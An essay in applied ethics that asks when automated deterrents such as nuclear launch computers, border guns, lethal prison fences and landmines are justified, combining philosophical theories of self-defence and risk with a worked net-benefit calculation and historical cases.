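If a state may harm people whom its citizens may not, its permission must come from somewhere other than its citizens. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish argued that self-defence is each citizen's right against the state to the law's protection from deadly threats. Ferzan replies that this explains at most why the state shouldn't punish a defender, not whether the defender wrongs the attacker by killing him. Ferzan concludes that people have a moral right to self-defence before any state exists, although each legal system adapts it to its own theory of government.

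Ferzan considers Bernhard Goetz, who had been mugged before and who shot four youths on the New York subway after one of them asked him for five dollars. She thinks that even if the state had failed to protect Goetz in the past, his claim of self-defence depended on whether he believed that these four were about to rob or kill him. The same presumably applies to a government whose allies have failed to protect it. Their failure leaves it with fewer alternatives, but it does not make the people in the enemy's cities attackers.

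If Ferzan is right, a state can't gain permission to kill innocent people by pooling its citizens' rights of self-defence, because no citizen has a right to kill, say, a schoolteacher to frighten her ruler. Hobbes would disagree, because he thought that people in a state of nature may do anything to anyone, including bystanders. Ferzan finds that hard to accept as an account of a moral right.

Societal-defence theories of punishment start from the same individual right. According to Cogley, they extend the principle Farrell used for self-defence, which lets a victim shift harm onto the person whose wrongdoing made it unavoidable. Someone else may do this on the victim's behalf, and Phillip Montague gives the state that role, arguing that a system of punishment shifts onto wrongdoers some of the harm that innocent people would otherwise suffer. Montague's *Justifying Criminal Punishment as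 Societal-Defense* (2022) again applies the principle behind individual self-defence to whole societies.

Boonin objected that a state could protect more people by punishing offenders' children too. In his example, harming each child would save five other innocent people. Cogley answers that the principle doesn't cover this policy, because it permits moving harm only onto the people responsible for it. A state that punished the children would be reducing total harm, which is a different aim and needs a different defence. A missile computer that deters a ruler by threatening his subjects also needs a different defence, because it too would move harm onto people who aren't responsible for it.

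In *A New Societal Self-Defense Theory of Punishment*, Hsin-wen Lee argues that a society may defend itself against potential threats as well as definite ones, as it does when it bans drunk driving without knowing who would have crashed into whom. That would also give a state more freedom, because it could build a deterrent before it had identified an enemy. But Lee warns that a government might not be entitled to set up an institution to do what private people are allowed to do. And because the right of self-defence derives from rights to life, liberty and property, those rights limit how anyone may exercise it.

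### Individual and collective defence

Philosophers of war disagree about whether a state's right to defend itself is anything more than the rights of its members. McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), holds that the same principles govern killing in war and individual self-defence. On this view, an army is an organised group of people defending themselves and each other. Walzer thinks a political community also has its own rights to territory and independence. These rest on its members' rights to a shared life, but the members hold them collectively.

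Walzer and McMahan would justify resistance differently if an invading army meant to replace the government and hurt only those who resisted. Walzer can say that the community may fight for its independence. McMahan has to justify killing the soldiers by appealing to the situation of the individuals involved. He might cite the importance of political freedom to each of many people, or the invaders' readiness to kill anyone who defends it. This might work, but it makes the permission to kill depend on how much the people stand to lose.

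The dispute therefore affects whether an automated gun may shoot invading soldiers. Walzer treats ordinary soldiers on both sides as legitimate targets, so a gun that shoots any soldier who crosses the line could be acceptable. McMahan thinks a soldier's liability to attack depends partly on how responsible he is for an unjust threat. A deceived conscript may be much less responsible than a volunteer, but the gun can't tell them apart.

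Whether the builder is a state matters less for uninvolved civilians, because both philosophers think it is normally wrong to attack them. The exception is what Walzer calls a supreme emergency, when a community faces imminent destruction or enslavement. He thinks a community may then override innocent people's rights, although an individual may not kill an innocent person to save himself. Walzer admitted that he wasn't sure how to explain this difference without treating communal life as more sacred than he believed it to be. Perhaps the difference is only that a community has more people to save. If so, the justification would depend on how many people are at risk, and it could also apply to a large private group.

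### What a state owes to foreigners

Many of the people whom a state deterrent endangers are foreigners who have no vote on it. A tourist who steals is bound by the law of theft, even though he couldn't vote on it, because he came under that law by entering the country. But a farmer in a neutral neighbouring state has stayed at home, and even a unanimous referendum in the state building the deterrent couldn't give it permission to put him at risk.

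A government may still favour its own citizens in some ways, such as building hospitals for them before it builds any abroad. A father can likewise feed his own children first, but he may not take food from the children next door. Enoch set aside what special relationship a state has with its citizens, but such a relationship would more easily justify spending extra money to protect them than shifting their danger onto other people.

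Farrell thinks a person who makes a threat must justify it to the person she threatens, because she is trying to control his choices. Civilians in a targeted city have at least as good a claim to a justification, even though the state making the threat isn't trying to influence what they do.

The philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Ferzan finds it useful for exposing unfair distributions of risk. She cites Ben Zipursky's argument that a rule against defending yourself until an attack is imminent may be unfair to women who can't protect themselves if they wait. A deterrent can distribute risk just as unevenly. Suppose it cuts each citizen's chance of dying in a war from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but raises each neutral person's chance from zero to 1 in 1,000. Someone equally likely to be a citizen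 or a neutral person would accept this, since her average risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. But the farmer might reasonably be unpersuaded, because he already knows he is neutral.

The government could better justify the deterrent to someone it puts at risk if war would have endangered him anyway, because preventing the war might make him safer too. Otherwise, the government should at least look for ways to reduce his risk, such as letting neutral inspectors examine the trigger or choosing targets that would send less fallout toward him.

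A ban on deterrents that add any risk to foreigners would be too strict, because it would rule out an interceptor whose debris had a tiny chance of landing across a border. We accept that aeroplanes fly over people who never travel in them, partly because most countries create similar risks for one another and share in the benefits. This reasoning is much weaker for missiles that only a few countries have.

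### How much of the distinction survives

The easiest difference to defend between private and state builders is in what they usually have to prove. An innocent person has the same right not to be killed by either. But a typical state has more alternatives to rule out, and it must be able to justify its device to people who can't escape it, some of whom live in other countries. Its duty to protect gives it more reason to act, and sometimes to act sooner, but doesn't permit it to harm more kinds of people.

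This leaves at least one common reaction unexplained. Suppose a billionaire connects his own nuclear missiles to a computer, and they protect a country as well as its government's missiles would, with the same risk to everyone else. Most people would probably find his system far more objectionable than the government's. The country's voters have a good reason to, because they can remove their government but not him. The farmer in a neutral state can't remove either. If the farmer is also entitled to object more strongly to the billionaire, the government has some authority over the farmer's safety that he never gave it, and it is unclear where that authority comes from.

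## The net social benefit test

Alexander's speed bumps jolt even a driver who is rushing an ill passenger to hospital. In *The Doomsday Machine*, he points out that the driver may be right to speed even though the town may also be right to jolt him for it, which is a puzzle for anyone who judges acts by their results.

A town would defend its speed bumps on the grounds that they save lives, not that passengers had been warned about them. Suppose that over five years the bumps prevent ten deaths and cause one, by delaying somebody who needs a doctor. Most people would accept that, especially as the bumps had probably made the patient safer crossing the road on every other day of her life.

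Nino thought anything a state makes needs this kind of defence. He held that the state must count every harm that would not have happened without the device, including harm people bring on themselves, which a private owner could ignore. By that standard, a state can't excuse a gun factory on the grounds that other people fire the guns.

### Necessary, sufficient or irrelevant

A utilitarian thinks a state should build a deterrent if and only if it does more good than any alternative. Nino thought net benefit was necessary but not sufficient. In his view, the state should aim to reduce harm but may not use some people as a means to benefit others, so even a useful punishment requires the offender to have consented to losing his immunity from punishment. The people targeted by a launch computer's missiles have given no such consent, so Nino's theory would apparently forbid threatening them,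 however many lives the threat saved.

Others think no calculation could make a nuclear threat permissible. Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, argues that both using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them are wrong. Someone who holds this view absolutely will consider net benefit irrelevant to the launch computer, but might still ask whether an interceptor did more good than harm.

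Kavka took a position between these. He assumed that the most useful act is the right one when a great deal is at stake, meaning that one option has far greater expected utility than the others or, where nobody can calculate expected utilities reliably, that the possible outcomes differ enormously. He limited this assumption to preventing harm, as opposed to gaining benefits, and to cases where people will probably suffer serious injustice if nobody acts. So net benefit could be sufficient in an emergency but not in general. It might justify a deterrent against nuclear attack, but not shooting people to reduce littering.

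### The test in symbols

The test is easiest to state as a comparison between an automated deterrent and the same weapons under human control.

- p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of an attack under human control and under automation.
- A is the harm an attack does, and R is the harm retaliation does.
- r and s are the chances that retaliation follows an attack under human control and under automation.
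- q is the yearly chance of mistaken activation that automation adds, and F is the harm one mistake does.
- C is any other yearly cost, in the same units.

Under human control, the expected yearly harm from attacks and the retaliation that follows them is p₀(A + rR). Under automation it is p₁(A + sR). Automation passes only if it reduces this harm by more than it adds in mistakes and other costs:

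p₀(A + rR) − p₁(A + sR) > qF + C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill 100 million people, and retaliation would kill another 100 million. A mistaken launch would kill 200 million, because the country it hit would fire back. Officers would retaliate after 80% of attacks and a computer after all of them. The chance of an attack is 0.1% a year when officers control the deterrent, and other costs are zero.

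With officers in charge, the expected toll is 0.1% of 180 million, or 180,000 deaths a year. Suppose the computer frightens the enemy enough to lower the chance of an attack to 0.08%. The expected toll is then 0.08% of 200 million, or 160,000. The computer saves 20,000 lives a year on average, so it passes the test if its mistakes kill fewer people than that. This requires q to stay below 0.01% (20,000 divided by 200 million), or one mistaken launch in 10,000 years.

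Suppose the computer lowers the chance of an attack only to 0.09%. The expected toll is 0.09% of 200 million, which is 180,000 again. The computer prevents one attack in ten, but each remaining attack kills more people because the computer always retaliates. Its benefit is therefore zero, so no added chance of a mistake is tolerable.

The second result doesn't depend on the chance of a nuclear attack, which nobody knows. If we ignore mistakes and other costs, the computer breaks even when p₁ divided by p₀ equals (A + rR) divided by (A + sR). Here that is 0.9, so the computer must cut the chance of an attack by more than a tenth. If officers would retaliate only half the time, it must cut the chance by more than a quarter. This is a problem for anyone who favors the computer on the grounds that officers might hesitate. The more often they would hesitate, the more room there is to strengthen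 the deterrent, but the more deaths the computer adds when deterrence fails.

Two papers offer some evidence about p₁. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found signs, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems may make nuclear threats more credible or effective. But in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played out nuclear crises against each other, and the pairing in which both sides' threats were most credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. This was one pairing in a simulation without human leaders, so we can't infer much from it about how often credible threats would fail to prevent nuclear use. Still, it's a reason not to assume that p₁ falls whenever credibility rises.

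The chances of retaliation and of a mistake also tend to rise together. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a four-member alliance that votes on whether to retaliate, and its choice of voting rule as a trade-off between answering real attacks and ignoring false alarms. Suppose each member independently votes to retaliate after 80% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. If one vote is enough, the alliance retaliates after 99.8% of real attacks and 3.9% of false alarms. If it needs two votes, the figures are 97.3% and 0.06%. Requiring the second vote weakens the deterrent slightly but prevents nearly all mistaken retaliation. Removing the officer from a launch system is a bit like requiring one vote instead of two.

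Money probably matters less to C than it seems. If the computer costs a billion dollars a year, and spending ten million dollars on safer roads would save one life, C is 100 deaths. More harm could come from the rival building a computer too. If the rival's computer is equally prone to mistakes and adds no protection, each computer's q has to stay below 0.005% in the first case.

The result of the test also depends on which alternative the deterrent is compared with. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, recalls an earlier calculation in which he compared American nuclear deterrence with unilateral disarmament. He estimated that a two-sided war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Judged by lives alone, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under it is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack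 would be under disarmament, and he didn't believe that it was. If Lackey was right, a launch computer could pass the test when compared with human officers and still fail it when compared with disarmament.

### Whose deaths count

The totals in the worked example conceal a difference between the two countries. Before any mistakes, the expected deaths per year are as follows.

| | Officers | Computer, p₁ = 0.08% | Computer, p₁ = 0.09% |
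|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's people | 100,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| Attacking state's people | 80,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 180,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 |

A defence minister who counted only her own citizens would set R to zero and F to 100 million. The last column would then show a saving of 10,000 lives a year, and she would accept a q of up to 0.01%. For humanity as a whole, the same computer has no net benefit even if it never makes a mistake, because the 10,000 lives saved at home are offset by 10,000 lost abroad. The minister can reach her conclusion even if her probabilities are correct, because she leaves out the people abroad.

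Counting deaths in neutral countries changes the answer again. Suppose that any exchange of missiles would also cause a famine that killed 200 million people in countries with no part in the war. With p₁ at 0.08%, retaliation is no more likely than it was under the officers (80% of 0.1% is also 0.08%), so the computer adds to the risk for neutral countries only if it makes a mistake. But a mistake would now kill 400 million people, so q must stay below 0.005%. With p₁ at 0.09%, retaliation becomes more likely and neutral countries can expect 20,000 more deaths a year, so the computer that looked acceptable to the minister would fail the test badly even if it never made a mistake.

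Future generations could matter more to this test than anyone now alive. *The Ethics of the Bomb*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, reports an argument that nuclear war would do much more harm to them than a temporary period of Soviet domination, since far more people are yet to be born than are now alive. Suppose an exchange had a 1% chance of ending humanity and so preventing a trillion future lives. If those lives count fully, q would have to stay below about 1 in 500,000 in the first case, but the limit would remain 1 in 10,000 for someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing. So a disagreement in population ethics can change the engineering requirement by a factor of fifty.

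Alexander gives less weight to harm suffered by forewarned wrongdoers, but this hardly affects the result. If a thousand leaders and officers ordered the attack and we ignore their deaths entirely, retaliation still kills 99,999,000 others.

### Rights and just-war proportionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one off without checking whether anyone is below. These acts differ morally in a way that probabilities don't obviously express. The formula has a similar limitation. It counts a death from the computer's deliberate retaliation the same as a death caused by a faulty sensor, though anyone persuaded by the hostage objection will think the first is worse.

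People may have a right not to be put at risk. Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive through a town where other people live, so defenders of this right have to let other considerations override it. The encyclopedia calls the difficulty of saying when they do the exemption problem. Net benefit seems to be part of the answer, because it's hard to see what could override the right if imposing the risk did more harm than good.

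The net social benefit test can't be the whole answer. If we simply add up harms, curing enough people's mild headaches could outweigh one man's death, but few of us think we may kill him to cure them. Alexander raised a related worry about Nino's theory, which seemed to allow a harsh penalty if it prevented enough petty offences. Nino replied that such intuitions were prejudices based on bad examples, and that people already accept long prison terms for theft. But he relied on the offender having chosen to risk the penalty, and he ruled out capital punishment, so his reply doesn't help to justify killing people in a targeted city.

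The ethics of war has a requirement that looks much like net benefit. In *Proportionalities*, Youngjae Lee (2024) distinguishes the proportionality that limits punishment from the kinds that apply to self-defence and war. In McMahan's statement of the criterion for war, the good an act is meant to achieve must outweigh its bad consequences, taking probabilities into account. A launch computer that has p₁ at 0.08% and makes very few mistakes might satisfy this criterion when its builders install it.

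But if the attack comes anyway, the launch will be grossly disproportionate to any military advantage it could bring, which is Kavka's paradox again. A supporter of the test can reply, with Farrell, that the installation is the only act to judge. But then nobody has justified the launch itself. McMahan also lists discrimination, which restricts whom an army may attack, as a separate criterion, so a threat to destroy cities could be proportionate and still be wrong.

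### Fairness in imposing risk

Contractualists compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) sets out a version on which an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A person can't reasonably reject a principle on the ground that it burdens her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

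Suppose p₁ is 0.08% and q is 0.005%. The computer then lowers expected deaths among the builder's people from 100,000 to 85,000 a year and raises them among the attacking state's people from 80,000 to 85,000. It passes the net benefit test because total expected deaths fall by 10,000 a year. If each country has 300 million people, the yearly risk of death falls by 1 in 20,000 for each of the builder's citizens and rises by 1 in 60,000 for each person on the other side. An ex ante contractualist, who judges complaints by people's prospects beforehand, would probably permit this.

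But if the builder has 1.2 billion people, the same saving comes to only 1 in 80,000 for each of them. The people on the other side now have the stronger individual complaint, although the totals haven't changed. So a computer can pass the test and still be unjustified on the ex ante view.

An ex post contractualist considers how people will fare once the expected harm has happened. In Endörfer's example, air travel exposes people under flight paths to a tiny risk from falling debris, and Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to it. Ex ante, a risk-neutral person would be indifferent between fifty cents for a one-in-a-million risk and a promise of $500,000 if the debris hits him. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to give Jeb fifty cents and tell him that nobody owes him anything more. The ex post view can explain why that would be callous, but it would ban flying unless victims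 could receive enough compensation.

That view would be strict about the 10,000 fenced safe houses, since the government can expect them to kill about one innocent person a year and can't compensate the dead. It might be more lenient about the launch computer. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. At a q of 0.005%, mistaken launches kill 10,000 people a year on average, but in almost every year they kill nobody. The harm therefore isn't foreseeable in this sense, and even an ex post contractualist might discount it. A theory that objected more to the fences than to the computer would seem to be mistaken.

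*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people don't know. Suppose engineers estimate the yearly chance of a mistaken launch at 1 in 20,000, but a wiring fault is bound to cause one in the first hard winter. On this view, the victims' complaint is almost as strong as if the builders had known about the fault.

In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) defends a stricter rule, that regulators should permit a socially beneficial risky activity only if nobody can expect to end up worse off because of it. In the first case, this rule would forbid any q above zero, because the attacking state's people face 80,000 expected deaths a year with or without the computer, and mistakes could only add to them. If the computer lowered the chance of an attack to 0.07%, its people would gain too, and the rule would allow a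 q of up to 0.01%, half of what the net benefit test would allow.

Morgan-Knapp suggests that regulators could help an activity meet the rule by requiring strict safety standards or by redirecting some of its benefits to the people who would otherwise lose. A government is unlikely to send money to its enemy's citizens, but it might share its early-warning data. Sharing the data could make a mistake less likely and would harm the government less than a war would.

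Lackey mentions another standard of fairness, from the legal scholar George Fletcher, under which people may impose risks on each other only if the risks are reciprocal, as they are among drivers. By Lackey's count, the states practising nuclear deterrence in 1985 had about a third of the world's population. Everyone else bore the risk without being able to impose a similar one in return, and the nuclear states were trying to keep it that way. But reciprocity is a poor guide by itself, because giving every country a launch computer would make the risks reciprocal and would be a disaster.

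Lackey also denied that the United States had made the world safer by not starting a preventive war, since a driver doesn't earn credit for not driving drunk. Likewise, a government can't show that its computer passes the net benefit test by comparing it with a reckless policy that it had no right to adopt.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Decision theorists say that people decide under risk when they know the relevant probabilities, as a gambler with fair dice does, and under uncertainty when they don't. A government considering a launch computer faces uncertainty, because nobody can run the computer for 10,000 years to see whether it launches by mistake.

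Engineers can estimate q from the failure rates of the parts, but their estimate could be wrong. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else. Suppose they put q at 0.001%, a tenth of the maximum allowed in the first case. If there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is 2%, the overall chance of a mistaken launch is about 0.021% a year, nearly all of it due to their possible error, and the computer fails the test.

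Backup systems help less when the same problem can make them all fail. Three safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 tries would all fail once in a billion tries if their failures were independent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a single fire could destroy all three. Likewise, the alliance's two-vote rule would catch far fewer false alarms if all four members relied on the same faulty satellite.

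Fixed yearly probabilities are a simplification. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* compares the chances of nuclear war to loaded dice, because the result of one throw can change the odds of the next. A near miss might frighten governments into being more careful. A crisis, which is when a computer's builders would most want it, could make both an attack and a mistaken launch more likely, so a computer that is acceptably safe on average might be at its most dangerous then.

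One response to uncertainty is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In the worked example this doesn't help, because the worst case is 200 million deaths with or without the computer. A more moderate kind of caution gives extra weight to catastrophes. Lackey imagines a dictator who will either execute one of 100 prisoners, chosen by lot, or run a lottery with a 1% chance of executing them all. Each prisoner has the same chance of dying either way. But if the 100 are the last speakers of a language, or everyone in a village, many people would think the second lottery was worse. If a government gives 200 million deaths in one war three times their usual weight, q can be no more than about 0.003% in the first case, and the second case fails the test outright.

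The precautionary principle, as treaties define it, allows governments to act against a suspected danger before they have proof of it. Supporters and opponents of the computer could both appeal to this, because one side suspects that the enemy will attack and the other suspects that the computer will malfunction. But launching after a false alarm would kill 200 million people, while failing to launch after a real attack would cause no additional deaths, at least if retaliation would no longer protect anybody. The certainty of retaliation is valuable only for its effect on the enemy beforehand, which nobody can measure. A government can also automate its missiles later, but it can't reverse a mistaken launch. When the estimates are this uncertain, that seems a good reason to keep the officers.

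### Whether a deterrent must pass, and whether passing is enough

Self-defence seems to show that net benefit isn't necessary. If five men try to murder a woman, she may kill all five, even though more people die than if she had let them kill her. By the same reasoning, a state might be allowed to kill 10,000 willing invaders to save 1,000 of its citizens.

The best reply is to give less weight to harm that people bring on themselves through serious wrongdoing, as Alexander did. The woman then passes the test. This discount isn't arbitrary, because the case for private devices rests on the same idea, but it doesn't apply to harm to third parties. If a device that harms third parties does more harm than good even after the discount, its builder can't justify to them the danger they are in. The test therefore seems necessary for devices that put third parties in serious danger.

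A government might still claim the right to put its own citizens first. If it counts each foreign death as half a domestic one, and p₁ is 0.09%, the computer has a small benefit and the government could tolerate a q of about 0.003%. But it would get that result only by shifting danger onto foreigners.

Passing the net social benefit test isn't enough to justify a deterrent. A computer that saves 20,000 of its builder's citizens a year and harms nobody else gets the same score as one that saves 30,000 of them and kills 10,000 people in neutral countries. People in the neutral countries have an obvious complaint against the second computer, and a positive total doesn't answer it. The government would have to show at least that it couldn't get most of the benefit without endangering these people, and that it had distributed the remaining risk fairly.

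A test that nobody can apply with confidence is still useful if the builder has to show that a system passes, because uncertainty then counts against the system. A town can try speed bumps for a year, count the accidents and remove the bumps if they do more harm than good. But if a government's computer passes only with a q below 0.01%, and its engineers can't tell whether q is 0.001% or 0.1%, the government has not shown that the computer passes.

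## Border guns, electrified fences and landmines

Unlike launch computers, some automated state deterrents have operated long enough for people to count the deaths. Between 1970 and 1984, East Germany fixed about 60,000 automatic guns, called SM-70s, to the fence on its border with West Germany. Each was a cone packed with TNT and about 80 steel cubes, and it fired when someone climbing or cutting through the fence disturbed one of the tripwires running along it. The SM-70s were in effect spring guns on a national scale. The army also buried mines, more than a million between 1961 and 1983 according to Schmole (2015) in *Verwundet geborgen*, a study of fugitives wounded at the border.

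The historians Hertle and Sälter report in *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* that Berlin prosecutors found the mines and SM-70s had killed 33 people. Mines also injured 253 people, of whom 101 (about 40%) were soldiers in the East German border force that had laid them. Birds set off so many SM-70s by landing on their wires that soldiers strung a dummy wire above for the birds to perch on. Deer, snow and falling branches continued to set off others.

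It is hard to say whether the fugitives had fair warning. People knew the border was deadly, and West Germans in Upper Franconia could watch soldiers laying the mines. But the East German government denied that the SM-70 existed. In March 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former East German prisoner living in the West, dismantled one to prove that it did. *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*, in the online archive Stasi-Mediathek, records that a secret police squad shot him dead a month later when he came back for another. That September, two boys who had run away from a children's home walked into a minefield without noticing it, and an explosion badly wounded both.

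The government's leaders thought that only the threat of death would deter enough people, but deaths damaged their reputation abroad, so they hid the deaths where they could, sometimes even from the victims' families. These aims conflicted, because a state can't properly warn its own citizens about a device while trying to keep foreigners from finding out about it. Schmole describes orders to prioritize moving the wounded out of sight of the West. In 1981 a mine wounded two seventeen-year-olds, and soldiers dragged them into the woods before anyone treated them. They reached hospital two hours after the explosion, and one died.

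Prosecutors attributed another 237 deaths since 1949 to gunfire or other violence by border guards, so having a human at the trigger gave fugitives little protection. The guards had orders to arrest or "annihilate" anyone who tried to cross, and their superiors congratulated those who killed. But a guard, unlike an SM-70, could miss on purpose, as Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin, publicly urged the guards to do in 1962.

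### The right to leave

After reunification, German courts convicted three former East German leaders of intentional homicide over deaths at the border. The case against two of them, Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler, concerned the deaths of seven young men, five of whom were killed by mines. The leaders complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the killings had not been crimes under East German law, so Germany was punishing them retroactively. The court unanimously rejected this argument in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

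The Court held that both the guards' orders and the use of mines and automatic guns, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution. It also found that the border regime violated the rights to life and freedom of movement in a United Nations covenant that East Germany had ratified in 1974. The European Convention on Human Rights permits killing only through force that is "absolutely necessary" for certain purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. The Court found that none of those purposes applied, because the fugitives were unarmed and threatened nobody.

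The Court was deciding whether Germany could convict the men, so its ruling doesn't establish that every automatic weapon violates the right to life. It objected both that the devices were indiscriminate and that the people they killed were only trying to leave. Perfect sensors would have answered only the first objection. Under the covenant, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this right for reasons such as national security, but the Court denied that preventing almost an entire population from leaving could be necessary for that purpose.

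The SM-70 therefore fails Alexander's wrongful act principle, whatever its benefits. The leaders argued that the border regime had been essential to East Germany's survival. But every person who stayed because of the guns lost a freedom he was entitled to, so the guns did more harm the more people they deterred. A defender might reply that a country suffers real harm when its doctors emigrate. That harm could not justify killing them, though it could justify paying them more or perhaps making them repay the cost of their training.

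There is also little sign that the guns themselves deterred many people. About two and a half million people fled between 1949 and 1961, when the Berlin Wall stopped the mass flight. The first SM-70 came nine years later. The guns and mines were gone by about 1985, but the next great exodus came only in 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria. The walls and guards may have been enough without the guns and mines.

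### California's prison fences

The European Convention allows force that is absolutely necessary to prevent the escape of someone lawfully detained. The Convention does not bind California, but the state's prisons have the real device closest to Alexander's fence. The California Code of Regulations' *Lethal Electrified Fences* defines such a fence as one "installed for the lethal infliction of injury to escaping incarcerated persons".

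Guards switched on California's first electrified prison fence at Calipatria State Prison in November 1993. Prison Legal News' *California DOC Starts Use of Electric Fence* describes it as 13 feet high and carrying 4,000 volts, with about nine times the current needed to kill a person. It stands between two other fences topped with razor wire, so that nobody touches it by accident. The regulation on these fences requires warning signs on the inner and outer perimeters and an inspection at least once per shift. The politician who sponsored the bill authorising the fences told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that prisons also notify every prisoner beforehand.

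The main purpose of California's lethal prison fences was to save money. The Los Angeles Times' *State Prison Prepares to Turn On Death Fence* reported that Calipatria would staff only two of its twelve gun towers, and that the state hoped to save $42 million a year with 19 fences. Escapes weren't a serious problem. Clarke's *Lethal Prison Electric Fences May Violate International Law* notes that escapes had fallen by 84% between 1972 and 1991, before the state had any of these fences.

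According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), no prisoner at Calipatria had tried to cross the fence by April 1994, but that covers only five months at a prison that already had armed towers. Comparing fenced prisons with unfenced ones wouldn't tell us much either. According to the California Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's Processes and Procedures* (2024), staff consider a prisoner's escape history when choosing between a secure facility, which generally has several physical barriers, and one with few, so the two groups of prisoners would probably have escaped at different rates anyway.

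But if Calipatria's warden was right when he said, "We already had a lethal perimeter", the fence only has to prevent as many escapes as the towers did, with a smaller combined loss of lives and money. By 1998 the state put the saving at $40 million a year. At one life for every $10 million, the rate assumed earlier for the launch computer, that saving is worth four lives a year. So if escapes stay the same, the fences pass the net benefit test as long as they kill fewer than four more people a year than the tower guards would have.

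This leaves out that taxpayers get the savings while prisoners bear the risk of electrocution. Alexander would say that any prisoner can avoid that risk by staying where he is. That is true of most prisoners, but less true of one who climbs during a psychotic episode or one who climbs to get away from someone with a knife. Alexander's satellite would spare both, and a guard in a tower might notice that something was wrong. A wrongly convicted prisoner may also have done nothing to lose his right to leave, although his detention is lawful. Farrell's limit on severity would rule out killing a burglar for escaping unless he was likely to do something much worse outside.

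California may also have a less harmful alternative. Clarke reports that the federal prison in Tucson, Arizona, has a "non-lethal/lethal" electric fence. If a non-lethal shock would stop most climbers until guards arrive, California needs a good reason to start with a lethal one.

The fences also electrocuted birds. India Environment Portal's *Birds are shielded from electric prison fences* (1998) gives the US Fish and Wildlife Service's figure of 3,000 migratory birds killed in about five years. These deaths exposed the state to federal wildlife law. The department tried cutting back vegetation and removing food, then hung nets at 13 prisons. According to CBS News (1998), the nets cost about $3.4 million and reduced the deaths by 90%. The fences saved about that much money in a month. The state could discover and mostly correct this mistake because the fences stayed in one place and staff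 looked at them every day.

### The case for banning landmines

Few minefields get that sort of attention. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, which go off automatically when a person steps on them or comes near. Members must also clear mined land and help victims. The treaty still permits explosives that a soldier sets off after seeing the target, as well as mines designed to respond only to vehicles.

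The argument for the ban is mainly about who gets hurt. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*. Of these, 1,955 died, according to the AFP report in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and half of the civilians of known age were children.

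These totals include victims of unexploded shells and of mines that armed groups made themselves. The mine-clearance charity MAG lists improvised mines as the leading cause of harm in 2024, with 2,077 casualties (*2025 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2025). So we can't use the totals to estimate how many people a fenced and mapped minefield in Finland would hurt, but they do show how long the danger can last. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as refugees came home after the war. Croatia finished clearing its mines in March 2026, about thirty years after its war ended.

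Warnings don't help much either. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes the Monitor's finding that children often mistake explosives for toys. MAG adds that poverty pushes farmers and herders onto land that may be mined. A farmer who understands the danger may still work that land because he has no other.

Turkey laid mines on former grazing land near a village, and one exploded when a nine-year-old boy, Erkan Erol, went in with other children to gather their sheep. *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006) reports that the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for violating the right to life because it hadn't done enough to keep civilians out. Strasbourg Observers (2017) criticises a later decision about a child and a minefield, in which the majority reasoned that complete protection would be impossible because human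 conduct is unpredictable, and two judges dissented. If a state can't keep children out of a minefield, that seems a better reason for not laying one than for excusing the state afterwards.

Of the treaty's 162 members, 94 have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields.

### Five countries leave

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They were the first members to do so. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. In a joint statement in March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers argued that their forces needed the freedom to use any weapon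 that might help defend NATO's eastern flank. They also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war.

A small army with a long border can't put soldiers everywhere, and mines are cheap, so governments leaving the landmine treaty have a stronger case than a desire to copy Russia. If Russia hoped to seize a town before NATO could send reinforcements, mines that delayed it by a few days might ruin the plan. The mines would be on the defenders' own land, so most of the civilians in danger would be citizens of the state that laid them. A government has to leave the treaty before a war, because a member that is fighting when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty in July 2025, but Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine has violated the ban by making and using new mines.

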